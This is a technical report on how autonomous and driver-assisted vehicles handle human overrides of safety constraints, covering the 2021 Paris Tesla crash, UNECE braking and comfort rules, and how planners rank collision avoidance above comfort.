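# Human override of automated safety constraints in autonomous vehicles

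## What it means to override an automated vehicle

Software that steers, brakes or accelerates a vehicle works within limits, which engineers call constraints. Some keep the ride comfortable or protect occupants from injury by the vehicle's motion, and others keep the vehicle from hitting anything. The software must obey some constraints and may break others only at a stated penalty. An override is a human input that takes priority over the software while the software is still active. Regulators, carmakers and researchers disagree about whether anyone should be able to override a safety constraint, and if so, who.

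Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when it detects an imminent collision, provides an everyday example of this conflict. Suppose a car brakes hard for a steel plate in the road. The driver can see that the plate is harmless and presses the accelerator to the floor, which stops the braking. The driver has overridden the constraint against hitting whatever is ahead, based on their own judgment that the object doesn't matter.

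*Rapport d'enquête technique sur l'accident d'un véhicule électrique* (2024), by the French land-transport accident bureau BEA-TT, describes a fatal crash that also involved the accelerator. On the evening of 11 December 2021, a taxi driver was driving a Tesla Model 3 up the avenue d'Ivry in Paris, a 30 km/h road, with three family members aboard. Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance package, was off. The car's automatic emergency braking engaged sharply, probably without cause, since the driver had noticed no obstacle nearby. He probably mistook this for the normal slowing of an electric car recovering energy, and pressed hard on the accelerator without realising it. The emergency braking ended and the car surged. He panicked and kept his foot down. The car entered the cycle lane, killed a cyclist at 118 km/h, then hit street furniture at 140 km/h and injured some twenty people.

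The driver said afterwards that the car had run by itself and that the brake pedal would not go down. BEA-TT concluded that he had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake and never realised it. It listed the accelerator's ability to cancel AEB as one of the contributing factors.

So nobody chose this override. The software could judge the driver's intent only from the controls, using thresholds Tesla had set. Pressing the accelerator past 90% of its travel cancelled the braking, as did pressing it more than 50% beyond its position when the braking began. Turning the steering wheel faster than 200 degrees per second or by more than 50 degrees also cancelled it, as did releasing the brake pedal half a second or more after the braking started. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), the AEB rule of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, lets the driver interrupt the braking by any "positive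 action" showing awareness of the emergency. Its first example is kick-down, a full press of the accelerator. The Paris driver pressed the accelerator far enough to meet Tesla's threshold without any idea of what was happening. The principle is still spreading. ICAT's *AIS 185* (2026), an Indian AEB standard modelled on the UN rule, also lets the driver take control at any time by steering or kick-down.

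France took the Paris crash, along with hundreds of reports of false braking, to the UN working party on automated vehicles in September 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025) records the reply from OICA, the carmakers' international association, that pressing the accelerator is one way to stop unwanted automatic emergency braking (AEB). OICA also wondered whether the AEB rules could be the main cause of a crash at 140 km/h in a city. OICA is right that the accelerator lets a driver override a false activation (an intervention when there was no real danger), but the difficulty is that the Paris driver pressed the same pedal by mistake.

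### Who is there to override

Who can override an automated vehicle depends on who is in it and what role that person has. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, defines the usual scale of driving automation. It runs from Level 0, with no sustained automation, to Level 5, where the automation can drive anywhere a person could.

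At Levels 1 and 2, a driver assistance system steers, controls the speed, or does both, and the driver stays responsible throughout. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems and states in its introduction that they assist the driver but never replace the driver. Any override comes from the driver, who should already be watching the road.

At Level 3, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task in some conditions. The driver may attend to something else but must take over when the system requests it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers one such system, automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The driver must wear a seat belt and be available to take over, but may watch a film on the car's own screen. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the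 system carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally stops the car.

In driverless operation, at Levels 4 and 5, the ADS needs nobody to take over, although a Level 4 system works only within set conditions. The vehicle may be empty or carry passengers who cannot reach any pedals. Anyone who wants to change what it does is a passenger, a worker in a remote centre, or someone in the street, such as a police officer. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) describes how the 2021 revision of J3016 clarified the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support.

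SAE International notes that crash-avoidance features such as AEB can appear in vehicles at any level, and that from Level 3 upwards crash avoidance is part of the ADS. The effect of an override therefore depends on the level. In the Paris taxi, the driver was already driving, and pressing the accelerator cancelled a single intervention by a separate safety function. Pressing the accelerator in a Level 3 car overrides the system that has been doing all the driving, and the person pressing it may have started watching the road only a second earlier.

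The levels are also less distinct than their numbering makes them look. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between the clarity that J3016 offers and what its users understand, though it adds that a clearly better scheme is hard to find. Newer assistance systems widen the gap. In January 2026 the UN working party endorsed rules under which a Level 2 car may start a manoeuvre such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on elsewhere. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) gives the nickname "Level 2++" for such systems. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's delegate warned they may come too close to an ADS. Drivers of these cars are legally in charge of manoeuvres they did not begin, and an override may be their first action in the manoeuvre.

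### Override, deactivation and suppression

UNECE Regulations 157 and 171 define override slightly differently. Paragraph 2.13 of Regulation 157 defines it as a situation in which the driver's input to a control has priority over the system's steering or speed control "while the system is still active". Paragraph 2.29 of Regulation 171 describes it as any action by which the driver temporarily intervenes on the assistance, using the brake, transmission, accelerator or steering. In practice, the definitions mean much the same thing, that the system stays on while the driver's input temporarily takes priority. A driver with Level 2 assistance who presses the accelerator to pass a lorry overrides the speed control, which resumes afterwards. If the driver brakes harder than the system, the speed control remains suspended until the driver takes a separate action to resume it.

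Deactivation means switching the system off, so that control passes to the human. For automated lane keeping, UNECE requires a dedicated control that guards against accidental use, for example by needing a long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs. The car must also ensure that the driver has control of the steering at that moment. An override also deactivates the system if the driver is holding the wheel and brakes harder than the system does. If the driver brakes with no hand on the wheel, the system stays active and starts prompting the driver to take over. AEB stays on when lane keeping is switched off.

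The 2020 text of UNECE's Regulation 152 sharply separates disabling AEB from overriding it. If a car has an AEB off switch, the switch must require at least two deliberate actions and must not work above 10 km/h, and AEB must come back on with each new ignition cycle. A driver who distrusts AEB can therefore disable it before each trip, but can only override it during an emergency.

Suppression means that the system reduces or ignores a human input, or holds back a response of its own. Regulation 157 permits the system to suppress driver input only when that input would create an imminent collision risk. An assistance system suppresses its own response when it cancels a lane change it had planned. UNECE's Regulation 171 forbids an active assistance system from suppressing the braking of an AEB system that has triggered.

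Other sources use these terms differently. BEA-TT writes that the Paris driver "deactivated" AEB, although he only interrupted it. OICA describes the driver as suppressing the braking. *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks* (Atkins, 2009) reverses the usual meaning of "override" and applies it to automation overriding the human. In this report's terms, the Paris driver's press was an override, and a car that ignored the press would have suppressed it.

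### More caution or less

A person can override an automated vehicle to make it more cautious, by telling it to slow down or stop, or less cautious, by telling it to go, speed up, or ignore an obstacle it has detected. Steering can do either, since a swerve may avoid one collision and cause another.

The rules for Level 3 systems treat braking and accelerating differently. Under UNECE's Regulation 157, braking harder than the system "shall" override its speed control, while pressing the accelerator "may" override it, but only so far as the car still meets the rest of the regulation. For Level 2 systems, UNECE's Regulation 171 requires a harder press on either pedal to prevail, which makes sense when the driver is responsible and watching the road.

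Almost nobody objects to an override that makes the car more cautious. If the person is wrong, the result is usually a delay or a jolt. A passenger also doesn't need to know whether the car's sensors are working properly to ask it to stop. But a request to ignore an obstacle is justified only if the person sees the situation better than the sensors do at that instant. If the person is wrong, the result is the collision that the constraint exists to prevent, and the victim may be somebody outside the car, as in Paris.

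Stopping can still be dangerous. Topalidou (2026), in *Drivers in France take legal action over 'phantom braking'*, reports a legal complaint by eleven drivers who say their cars braked suddenly and without warning, in one account on a motorway at 100 km/h. If a lorry is close behind, pressing the accelerator is safer than letting the car stop unnecessarily. Calling an override "less cautious" therefore relies on the system's picture of the road, and is wrong when that picture is wrong. The dispute over this kind of override is hard to settle because nobody can tell, in the second or two available, whether the driver or the system is right.

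### The channels and the time each one has

A person can change an automated vehicle's behaviour in several ways, which work on very different time scales. The French transport ministry's form for reporting false braking, *Signalements freinages intempestifs* on Démarche numérique, lists those available to a driver: using the accelerator, brake or steering wheel, or switching the assistance off. Driverless vehicles add other ways.

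| Channel | Who uses it | Rough time available or needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedals and steering wheel | Driver | Under 1 second to about 4 seconds |
| Off switch for assistance or automated driving | Driver | One second to several seconds |
| Off switch for AEB | Driver | Before the trip, or at very low speed |
| Stop button | Passenger | A few seconds to half a minute |
| Remote staff | Worker elsewhere | Tens of seconds to minutes |
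| Hand signals, a call to the operator, moving the vehicle by hand | Police and firefighters | Tens of seconds to minutes |

The pedal figure follows from the rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB), UNECE Regulation 152. It requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking for a car ahead, when the system can anticipate the collision that early. For a pedestrian, the warning can come as late as the braking itself. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 5 m/s², the least the regulation allows, stops in 2.8 seconds. With a 0.8-second warning, the driver has under four seconds before the car stops to notice the braking, look for a cause, decide there is none and move a foot, and less if the car brakes harder.

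A driver who has stopped paying attention gets more time to respond, but the extra time helps only when no collision is imminent. Under UNECE Regulation 171, a Level 2 car travelling above 10 km/h must warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds and escalate the warning within three more. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin bringing itself to a safe stop within ten seconds of the escalation, or about 18 seconds after the driver looked away.

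The last three rows of the table are estimates based on the steps involved, since the UN rules discussed here deal with the driver. A passenger has to notice a problem, find the button and press it, and the vehicle then has to find somewhere to stop. Remote staff must receive the call, look at the camera images and understand the situation before they can give advice (remote assistance) or steer the vehicle themselves (remote driving). A firefighter who needs a driverless car moved off a hose may have to reach those same staff first. None of these people can respond in time to a braking event that ends within four seconds. They can help when a vehicle has stopped and will not move, a constraint that somebody may also want to override.

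There are four competing views on how to design these channels. The oldest is that the driver should be able to override the vehicle at any time, in either direction. The second, which Atkins set out using aircraft as case studies, is that the human should have authority until the risk becomes grave, at which point the automation can refuse or overrule a dangerous command. The third is a compromise in which the override stays available but takes more effort as the danger grows, so that an accidental or panicked press is less likely to succeed. The fourth is to move the override from the car to remote staff, who can study the scene without being in it.

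## How limits on comfort and human tolerance are written into control software

Engineers decide in advance how hard an autonomous vehicle may brake, steer and accelerate when no person intervenes. They write most of these decisions as limits on acceleration and on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Braking and speeding up produce longitudinal acceleration, while steering produces lateral acceleration. Good tyres on a dry road can slow a car at roughly 8 to 10 m/s², close to the 9.8 m/s² at which a falling object accelerates, but ordinary driving uses a fraction of that.

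Jerk matters because people need time to brace against acceleration. At a jerk of 2.5 m/s³, a car takes 1.2 seconds to reach 3 m/s² of braking. At 20 m/s³ it takes 0.15 seconds, which is less time than a person needs to react.

### Discomfort, sickness and falls

A comfort limit keeps normal driving pleasant and predictable. A tolerance limit marks the point beyond which the motion itself may injure people or knock them over, and it depends heavily on who is aboard. A seated adult in a seat belt can usually tolerate the hardest braking that the tyres allow, though the belt may bruise them and strains the neck by holding the chest back while the head keeps moving. A passenger standing in a shuttle falls over at a much lower deceleration.

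The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers driverless vehicles, limits the combined horizontal acceleration of vehicles meant to carry standing or unrestrained people to 2.4 m/s² and their jerk to 5 m/s³, unless specific traffic rules apply. Combined acceleration is the square root of the sum of the squared longitudinal and lateral accelerations. A shuttle braking at 2 m/s² in a bend therefore has only about 1.3 m/s² left for lateral acceleration. The Commission accepts that an emergency may justify exceeding these limits.

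Much weaker motion can make people ill if it goes on long enough. To account for this, engineers following ISO 2631-1, the international standard on whole-body vibration, measure acceleration over a whole ride. They filter the recording to give more weight to the frequencies people feel most, then take the root mean square. A result below about 0.3 m/s² counts as not uncomfortable, and one above 2 m/s² as extremely uncomfortable.

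For motion sickness, the filter gives most weight to slow movement, between about 0.1 and 0.5 cycles per second. The engineer squares the filtered acceleration, sums it over time and takes the square root to get a dose. Dividing the dose by three gives a rough percentage of people who would vomit. Half an hour at a filtered 0.5 m/s² gives a dose of about 21, or 7% of passengers. The formula describes vertical motion, such as a ship's, so it is only a guide for cars, where stop-start driving produces horizontal motion. A measure that covers a whole ride is also little help in deciding how to brake in the next second, so rules for vehicle control mostly cap acceleration and jerk directly.

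### What people will accept

Published thresholds for comfortable jerk differ by a factor of ten. *Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021), a driving simulator study, classifies jerk up to 1 m/s³ as comfortable, up to 2 m/s³ as acceptable, and anything higher as unsafe. *Test Case Generation for Drivability Requirements of an Automotive Cruise Controller* (2023) treats jerk up to 10 m/s³ as comfortable for the driver and passengers. Both took their thresholds from earlier work, and neither study asked passengers what they found comfortable.

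Part of the gap may come from how people measure jerk. A spike of 10 m/s³ that lasts a tenth of a second changes the acceleration by only 1 m/s², which a passenger may barely notice. The same jerk held for half a second takes the car from coasting to braking at 5 m/s², so a threshold means little without a duration. Calling jerk above 2 m/s³ "unsafe" is also misleading, because a car braking for a child has to exceed that level.

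Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows down behind other traffic. ISO (2010), the international standards body, used lateral accelerations of 2.0 to 2.3 m/s² to specify how well these systems must follow another car round a bend. It took the values from how 95% of drivers behave in curves. In a bend with a radius of 125 metres, 2.3 m/s² corresponds to a speed of about 61 km/h.

But those drivers were holding the wheel and knew when the bend was coming. A passenger reading a phone isn't steering and doesn't know when the bend is coming, so would probably want a gentler ride. Drivers' own choices are reasonable evidence for setting limits in a Level 2 car, whose driver is watching the road, but weaker evidence for a robotaxi.

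### The numbers in the rules

The main limits come from UNECE Regulations 157 (Level 3 automation) and 171 (Level 2), the European Commission's rules for driverless vehicles, and ISO 15622 for adaptive cruise control.

| Rule | What it limits | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157 (2023 text) | Braking above which the manoeuvre counts as an emergency | 5.0 m/s² |
| | Braking in a minimum risk manoeuvre | Aim for 4.0 m/s² or less |
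| | Lateral acceleration added by a lane change | Aim for 1 m/s² or less |
| | Braking during a lane change into a regular lane | 2 m/s² |
| Regulation 171 (2024 text) | Lateral acceleration up to which the maker may specify lane keeping | 3 m/s² for cars and vans, 2.5 m/s² for buses and lorries |
| | Lateral jerk, averaged over half a second | 5 m/s³ |
| EU 2022/1426 | Combined horizontal acceleration with standing or unrestrained people | 2.4 m/s² |
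| | Jerk with standing or unrestrained people | 5 m/s³ |
| | Braking in a minimum risk manoeuvre | Aim for 4.0 m/s² or less |
| ISO 15622 (2010 edition) | Braking, averaged over 2 seconds | 3.5 m/s² |
| | Jerk when braking, averaged over 1 second | 2.5 m/s³ |
| | Speeding up | 2.0 m/s² |

Regulation 157 uses the wording "aim" for its 4.0 and 1 m/s² figures. In the introduction to Regulation 171, UNECE explains that a system must always meet a requirement phrased as "shall", whereas one phrased as "shall aim to" may not always be appropriate or achievable. Regulation 157 also lets the minimum risk manoeuvre brake harder for very short periods, for instance to jolt an unresponsive driver, or when the vehicle has a severe failure.

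Some limits apply to an average, so a car can briefly exceed them. ISO limits braking to an average of 3.5 m/s² over any two seconds. A car can brake harder than that for part of the time, as long as it loses no more than 7 m/s (25 km/h) over the two seconds. UNECE's lateral jerk limit similarly allows lateral acceleration to change by at most 2.5 m/s² in half a second, whether the change is sudden or gradual.

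Cruise control limits also vary with speed. *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) gives ISO 15622 limits that fall from 5 m/s² at low speed to 3.5 m/s² at high speed for braking, and from 4 to 2 m/s² for acceleration. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) uses a jerk limit of 5 m/s³ below 5 m/s and 2.5 m/s³ above 20 m/s. Vehicles need to be able to brake more sharply in low-speed traffic because the gaps are short and the whole stop may last only a second or two.

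Several of these rules are changing. ISO (2018), the third edition, replaced the 2010 edition. It extended the standard to cruise control that works down to a standstill and removed the classes for curves. ISO has since circulated a draft of the fourth edition to its members. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h but did not change the 2.4 m/s² and 5 m/s³ limits.

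The Council of the EU listed UN Regulations 157 and 171 among the many that the UN's vehicle-rules forum could amend in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs traces the proposed changes to both to a task force checking whether existing vehicle rules suit automated driving systems. A new UN regulation for such systems in general is also in draft, provisionally numbered 185 (unrelated to India's AIS 185). According to the UN (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. For the parallel global technical regulation, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a May 2026 proposal to set a deceleration figure of 4 m/s² for a vehicle falling back to a stop, the same as in the existing rules.

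### Where normal braking ends

UNECE Regulation 157 uses a deceleration of 5 m/s² to separate emergency manoeuvres from other driving. It defines an imminent collision risk as the risk of a collision that braking below 5 m/s² cannot avoid, and it classes any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may brake as hard as the car can, and it must continue the manoeuvre until the risk has gone or the driver has deactivated the system.

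For a stationary obstacle, the boundary can be converted into a distance. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs v²/(2a) to stop. At 50 km/h and 5 m/s², that is 19 metres, which the car would cover in 1.4 seconds at its present speed. At 130 km/h, it is 130 metres, or 3.6 seconds, so a stopped lorry on a motorway can legally become an emergency at that distance.

The 5 m/s² figure is a convention. The human body has no threshold at that point, and a belted passenger would find 4.9 m/s² about as unpleasant as 5.1 m/s². The figure is useful because it gives engineers, test laboratories and crash investigators a shared standard for judging whether the car was driving normally.

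### Comfort limits that protect other people

These comfort limits also give other people time to respond, because they keep the vehicle's motion gentle. UNECE Regulation 171 requires that acceleration and braking by an assistance system "remain manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic", except when harder braking is needed for safety. It sets no numerical limit for this requirement, which it places under the heading of controllability.

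A mistake by the system is manageable if the driver has time to correct it. Suppose an assistance system on a straight road starts steering the wrong way, and the car's lateral acceleration builds steadily at 5 m/s³ up to 3 m/s². The car moves one metre sideways in about 1.1 seconds. If the acceleration jumped to 3 m/s² at once, the car would move that far in about 0.8 seconds. An attentive driver with hands on the wheel could use the extra 0.3 seconds, although both times are short.

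Sudden braking can endanger the traffic behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, 1.5 seconds apart. If the first brakes at 3 m/s², and the second driver reacts after 1.4 seconds and brakes equally hard, they stop about 3 metres apart. If the first car brakes at 8 m/s² and the second manages only 6 m/s², the second hits the first. A false activation at full braking force can therefore cause a crash, as the French drivers who complained of phantom braking feared.

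Under UNECE Regulation 157, an automated system changing lane in ordinary traffic must not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3.0 m/s². The calculation allows up to 1.4 seconds before the other driver starts braking. During a minimum risk manoeuvre, the system aims to keep the other vehicle's braking below 3.7 m/s². After an ordinary disturbance, such as another car cutting in, the system must restore its following distance without harsh braking, partly so that a small slowdown does not grow as it spreads to the cars behind.

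Braking limits can also keep cruise control from slowing in time when traffic ahead slows quickly. *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) describes a case with a tight limit in which the driver had to take over at 10 m/s, when the gap was already unsafe. The researchers also recorded two cars on the road going from about 55 mph to a standstill in ten seconds. The braking averaged only about 2.5 m/s² but peaked at around 5 m/s², almost double the limit they saw in their cruise control data, so a limit that is high enough for the average braking in a stop can still be too low for the peak.

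### Stopping for a pedestrian

A limit on how hard the software can brake can determine whether a car stops in time. If a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) detects a pedestrian standing in the road 25 metres ahead, it needs 32 metres to stop at a constant deceleration of 3 m/s², but only 12 metres at 8 m/s².

Those figures assume that the full braking force arrives instantly. With a jerk limit j, braking builds from zero to a over a time a/j. During that time the car loses a²/(2j) of its speed and covers va/j − a³/(6j²). It then stops from the remaining speed at the constant rate a. Adding the two distances gives:

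d = v²/(2a) + va/(2j) − a³/(24j²)

The first term is the ordinary stopping distance, and the second is the extra distance the car travels because braking builds up gradually. The third is a small correction, since the car is already slowing during the build-up. The formula holds as long as the car is still moving when it reaches full braking.

| Maximum braking | Jerk limit | Stopping distance | At the pedestrian, 25 m ahead |
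|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | None | 32 m | Hits at 24 km/h |
| 3 m/s² | 20 m/s³ | 33 m | Hits at 25 km/h |
| 3 m/s² | 2.5 m/s³ | 40 m | Hits at 34 km/h |
| 8 m/s² | 2.5 m/s³ | 31 m | Hits at 31 km/h |
| 8 m/s² | 20 m/s³ | 15 m | Stops 10 m short |
| 8 m/s² | None | 12 m | Stops 13 m short |

In the fourth row, a car that may brake at 8 m/s², but must build up to it at 2.5 m/s³, still hits the pedestrian at 31 km/h because it reaches the pedestrian before it reaches full braking. Raising the limit on acceleration helps little unless the limit on jerk rises as well. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* also identified jerk as a key constraint when it compared cruise control with a model of a human driver braking. Its simulated cruise control took two seconds to build up to 3 m/s² at 1.5 m/s³.

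These figures leave out the time needed to detect the pedestrian and decide to brake. The car travels another 1.4 metres in each tenth of a second, so the car that stops 10 metres short has about 0.7 seconds to do both.

UNECE's definition of an imminent collision risk uses a braking threshold of 5 m/s² but does not mention jerk. In the example, stopping within 25 metres takes a steady 3.9 m/s², so the pedestrian is not yet an imminent collision risk under that definition when detected. But to stop in time without exceeding 5 m/s², the car would have to build up its braking at about 6 m/s³, more than twice the jerk limit ISO sets for cruise control at higher speeds.

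In practice the car can still switch to harder braking. If it begins gently, increasing its deceleration at 2.5 m/s³, the constant deceleration needed to stop in time exceeds 5 m/s² about half a second later. If the car then switches to a deceleration of up to 8 m/s², increasing at up to 20 m/s³, it stops about 5 metres short of the pedestrian. The initial gentle braking uses up half the margin, and the pedestrian's safety then depends on the car switching promptly.

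### Where the limits sit in the software

A vehicle may apply its limits in several places at once. One is the planner, software that chooses a path and speed for the next few seconds, usually in short time steps. If the limits are hard, the planner chooses only from paths that keep acceleration within range at every step and change it between steps by no more than the jerk limit times the step length. With a jerk limit of 2.5 m/s³ and steps of 0.1 seconds, braking can increase by at most 0.25 m/s² per step. Designers must decide in advance which limit to relax if every permitted path ends in a collision.

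The simplest way to enforce a hard limit on acceleration is to clip it. In *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems*, a car-following model calculates a desired acceleration, F, and the controller applies min(a_max, max(a_min, F)), which replaces any value outside the permitted range with the nearest limit. The paper warns that such limits can make the following behaviour unstable or even lead to collisions. It also describes a smoother version, in which the acceleration moves towards the clipped value over a short time constant. If the constant is half a second, a command to brake at 3 m/s² starts with a jerk of 6 m/s³, which then tapers off. The smoothing adds a delay, so the constant has to stay small.

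A rate limiter closer to the brakes and steering caps how much the command may change in each control cycle. Engineers like rate limiters because they are simple to test and still work if the planner malfunctions. But they also slow justified commands. If the planner assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s² and a jerk of 20 m/s³, but a limiter downstream holds jerk to 2.5 m/s³, the planner calculates a stopping distance of 15 metres and the car takes 31.

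Many planners instead treat discomfort as a penalty. They score each possible path with a weighted sum of terms such as squared acceleration, squared jerk, delay and closeness to other road users, and choose the path with the lowest total. For a stop at constant braking, squared acceleration summed over the duration of the stop equals a × v, where a is the deceleration and v is the initial speed. From 50 km/h that is about 42 at 3 m/s² and 111 at 8 m/s², before weighting. The planner will choose the harsher stop only if it reduces the other penalties by more than the weighted difference, for example by avoiding a predicted collision. Penalties alone do not forbid any level of braking. Because the car's behaviour depends on the balance of the weights, a regulator cannot compare a weight with a figure such as 4.0 m/s², and someone has to measure the braking in a drive or simulation.

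The limit is even harder to find in learned software. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, usually in simulation, and developers subtract points from its reward for harsh acceleration or jerk. The program may learn to drive gently even though no line of its code states a limit. If it instead learns by copying recordings of human drivers, its standard of comfort comes from how they drove, including their bad habits. Neither kind of program has a comfort setting that a person could switch off in an emergency, although developers can apply a clip or a rate limiter to its output.

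Engineers can still test such software against written limits. *Test Case Generation for Drivability Requirements of an Automotive Cruise Controller* describes a team that set its requirements before developing the controller. After every change, the car had to settle within 3 km/h of the desired speed within 30 seconds. Its acceleration had to stay between −3.5 and 5 m/s², its jerk within 10 m/s³, and its pitching (the nose dipping or rising) within 3 rad/s². The team chose the pitch and acceleration thresholds through simulator experiments, then checked the pitch figure against published studies. Such requirements apply equally to a clip, a cost function or a learned program because they concern only how the car moves.

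## How collision avoidance is ranked above comfort, and how the ranking can fail

Comfort and collision avoidance often require different amounts of braking, so a vehicle's software needs a method for ranking one above the other. Some methods prioritize safety more strictly than others, and some are too slow for a computer that must produce a new plan every tenth of a second.

Suppose a car is approaching a stopped van and its planner has two options. Plan A brakes hard and keeps the full gap the software requires. Plan B brakes gently and leaves a gap 4% smaller than required. The software scores discomfort as 6 for Plan A and 1 for Plan B, and the clearance violation as 0 for Plan A and 0.04 for Plan B.

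### Adding up the costs

The simplest method is the weighted sum described earlier, in which the planner picks the plan x with the lowest total:

J(x) = w₁r₁(x) + w₂r₂(x) + … + wₙrₙ(x)

Each r measures how badly the plan does on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. With a weight of 1 on discomfort and 100 on clearance, Plan A's total is 6 and Plan B's is 1 + 100 × 0.04 = 5. The planner picks Plan B because its total is lower. It picks Plan A only if the clearance weight exceeds 125, because Plan A has 5 more points of discomfort and 125 × 0.04 = 5.

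Picking Plan B isn't necessarily a mistake. If the required gap is two metres, the car stops 8 centimetres too close and nobody is hurt. If Plan B had fallen 40% short, its total cost would have been 41 and the planner would have rejected it by a wide margin. A weight of 126 is enough to rule out Plan B here, but smaller shortfalls need higher weights. If Plan B fell 0.4% short, the weight would have to exceed 1,250, and no finite weight is high enough for every possible shortfall.

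If the weights are positive, any available plan that is better on one count than the plan a weighted sum chooses must be worse on another. But the weighted sum doesn't guarantee which count is sacrificed. It can also miss reasonable compromises, such as a Plan C with discomfort 4 and violation 0.02. Plan C has a lower weighted sum than Plan A only if the clearance weight is below 100, and a lower one than Plan B only if the weight is above 150, so it is never chosen, whatever the weight. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, list missed compromises among the drawbacks of weighted sums, and add that good weights vary so much between traffic scenes that tuning them takes a lot of work.

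### Hard constraints and slack variables

Engineers can instead take clearance out of the sum and make it a constraint: minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0, where f is discomfort and g is positive when the car is too close. Only Plan A satisfies this constraint. But if somebody steps out so late that every plan breaks it, the problem has no solution, and the planner returns no plan in an emergency.

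A slack variable, s, solves this by measuring how far the plan breaks the constraint:

minimise f(x) + ρs, subject to g(x) ≤ s and s ≥ 0

The planner can now always find an answer, and ρ sets the price of each unit of violation.

The choice between a linear penalty, as above, and a squared one matters a great deal. Suppose the car can also choose any braking between Plan A and Plan B, and every 0.01 of clearance it gives up saves 1.25 points of discomfort. With a shortfall of s, discomfort is then 6 − 125s. The linear penalty brings the total to 6 − 125s + ρs, which is lowest at s = 0 whenever ρ is above 125. Engineers call such a penalty exact because the car keeps the full gap once ρ exceeds a finite threshold. The threshold, here 125, is the rate at which comfort improves as the constraint loosens. It changes from scene to scene, so designers have to set ρ above the highest threshold they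 expect.

With a squared penalty, the total is 6 − 125s + ρs², which is lowest at s = 125/(2ρ). That is about 0.006 when ρ is 10,000 and 0.00006 when ρ is a million. This value of s never reaches zero, because the penalty for a very small violation is almost zero.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, July 2026) describes a controller that plans three seconds ahead, ten times a second. It sorts its rules into four tiers, with weights of 100 million for safety, 100,000 for traffic regulations, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency. Control theorists had worked out the case for exact penalties by 2000, but the controller uses squared penalties because its solver ran more reliably with them.

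Because the weights are so far apart, the planner gives up very little safety for comfort. Exceeding the comfort limit on braking by 1 m/s² adds the same penalty as cutting about 0.2 millimetres off the three-metre collision buffer. The weakness is that all the rules in a tier share one slack variable at each time step, so only the worst violation is penalised. Collision avoidance shares its tier with staying inside the road edge. If the car has to break the road-edge rule by half a metre, it can also cut about 8 centimetres off the collision buffer without increasing the penalty.

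The researchers tested the controller in simulation on 150 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. Across 16 safety and traffic rules, it scored 93.6% compliance, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the recorded human driving and about 91.5% to 92% for two simpler planners. The shortfall against the human grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points when the researchers gave all four tiers the same moderate weight, and to 1.03 points when they raised all four weights to 100 million. This suggests that the order of the weights, rather than their size, protected the important rules. The car did worse on some individual rules than the averages suggest. It trailed the human by 2.9 points at keeping off surfaces it should not drive on and by 2.3 points at keeping to the speed limit, mostly in the scenes where it strayed furthest from the human's path.

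Half of the plans took 28 milliseconds or less to compute on a workstation, but the slowest took 5.7 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 80 metres. Limiting the solver to 90 milliseconds cut the slowest time to 104 milliseconds. About 12% of plans hit that limit, and in those cases the car used the best plan found by then.

Hajieghrary and colleagues treat collision avoidance as a soft constraint, but their controller can never brake harder than 5 m/s². It also clips lateral acceleration to 2.8 m/s² and lateral jerk to 2.5 m/s³ after planning. A car built this way would hit an obstacle rather than exceed those limits, even though safety has the highest weight. The limits would be reasonable if another system in the vehicle could brake harder, but anyone checking the ranking also has to look for limits outside it.

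### Lexicographic ranking

Lexicographic ranking works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. The planner first finds the lowest possible violation of the top rule, c₁*. It then solves for each lower rule in turn:

minimise cᵢ(x), subject to cⱼ(x) = cⱼ* for every higher rule j

Plan A scores (0, 6) and Plan B scores (0.04, 1), where the first number is for collision avoidance, the second is for discomfort, and lower is better. The planner compares the first numbers and chooses Plan A, and it would do so even if Plan A's discomfort were 6,000. This method guarantees that an improvement on a lower-ranked rule never outweighs a worse result on a higher-ranked one, and nobody has to tune a weight.

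Under this strict ranking, a tiny difference on a higher rule outweighs any difference on a lower one. Halder and colleagues give the example of two plans that score (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), where lower is better. The first plan wins by 0.001 on the higher rule, a difference a car's sensors could hardly measure, despite scoring much worse on the lower rule. The method is also slow, since each rule needs its own optimisation with more constraints than the last.

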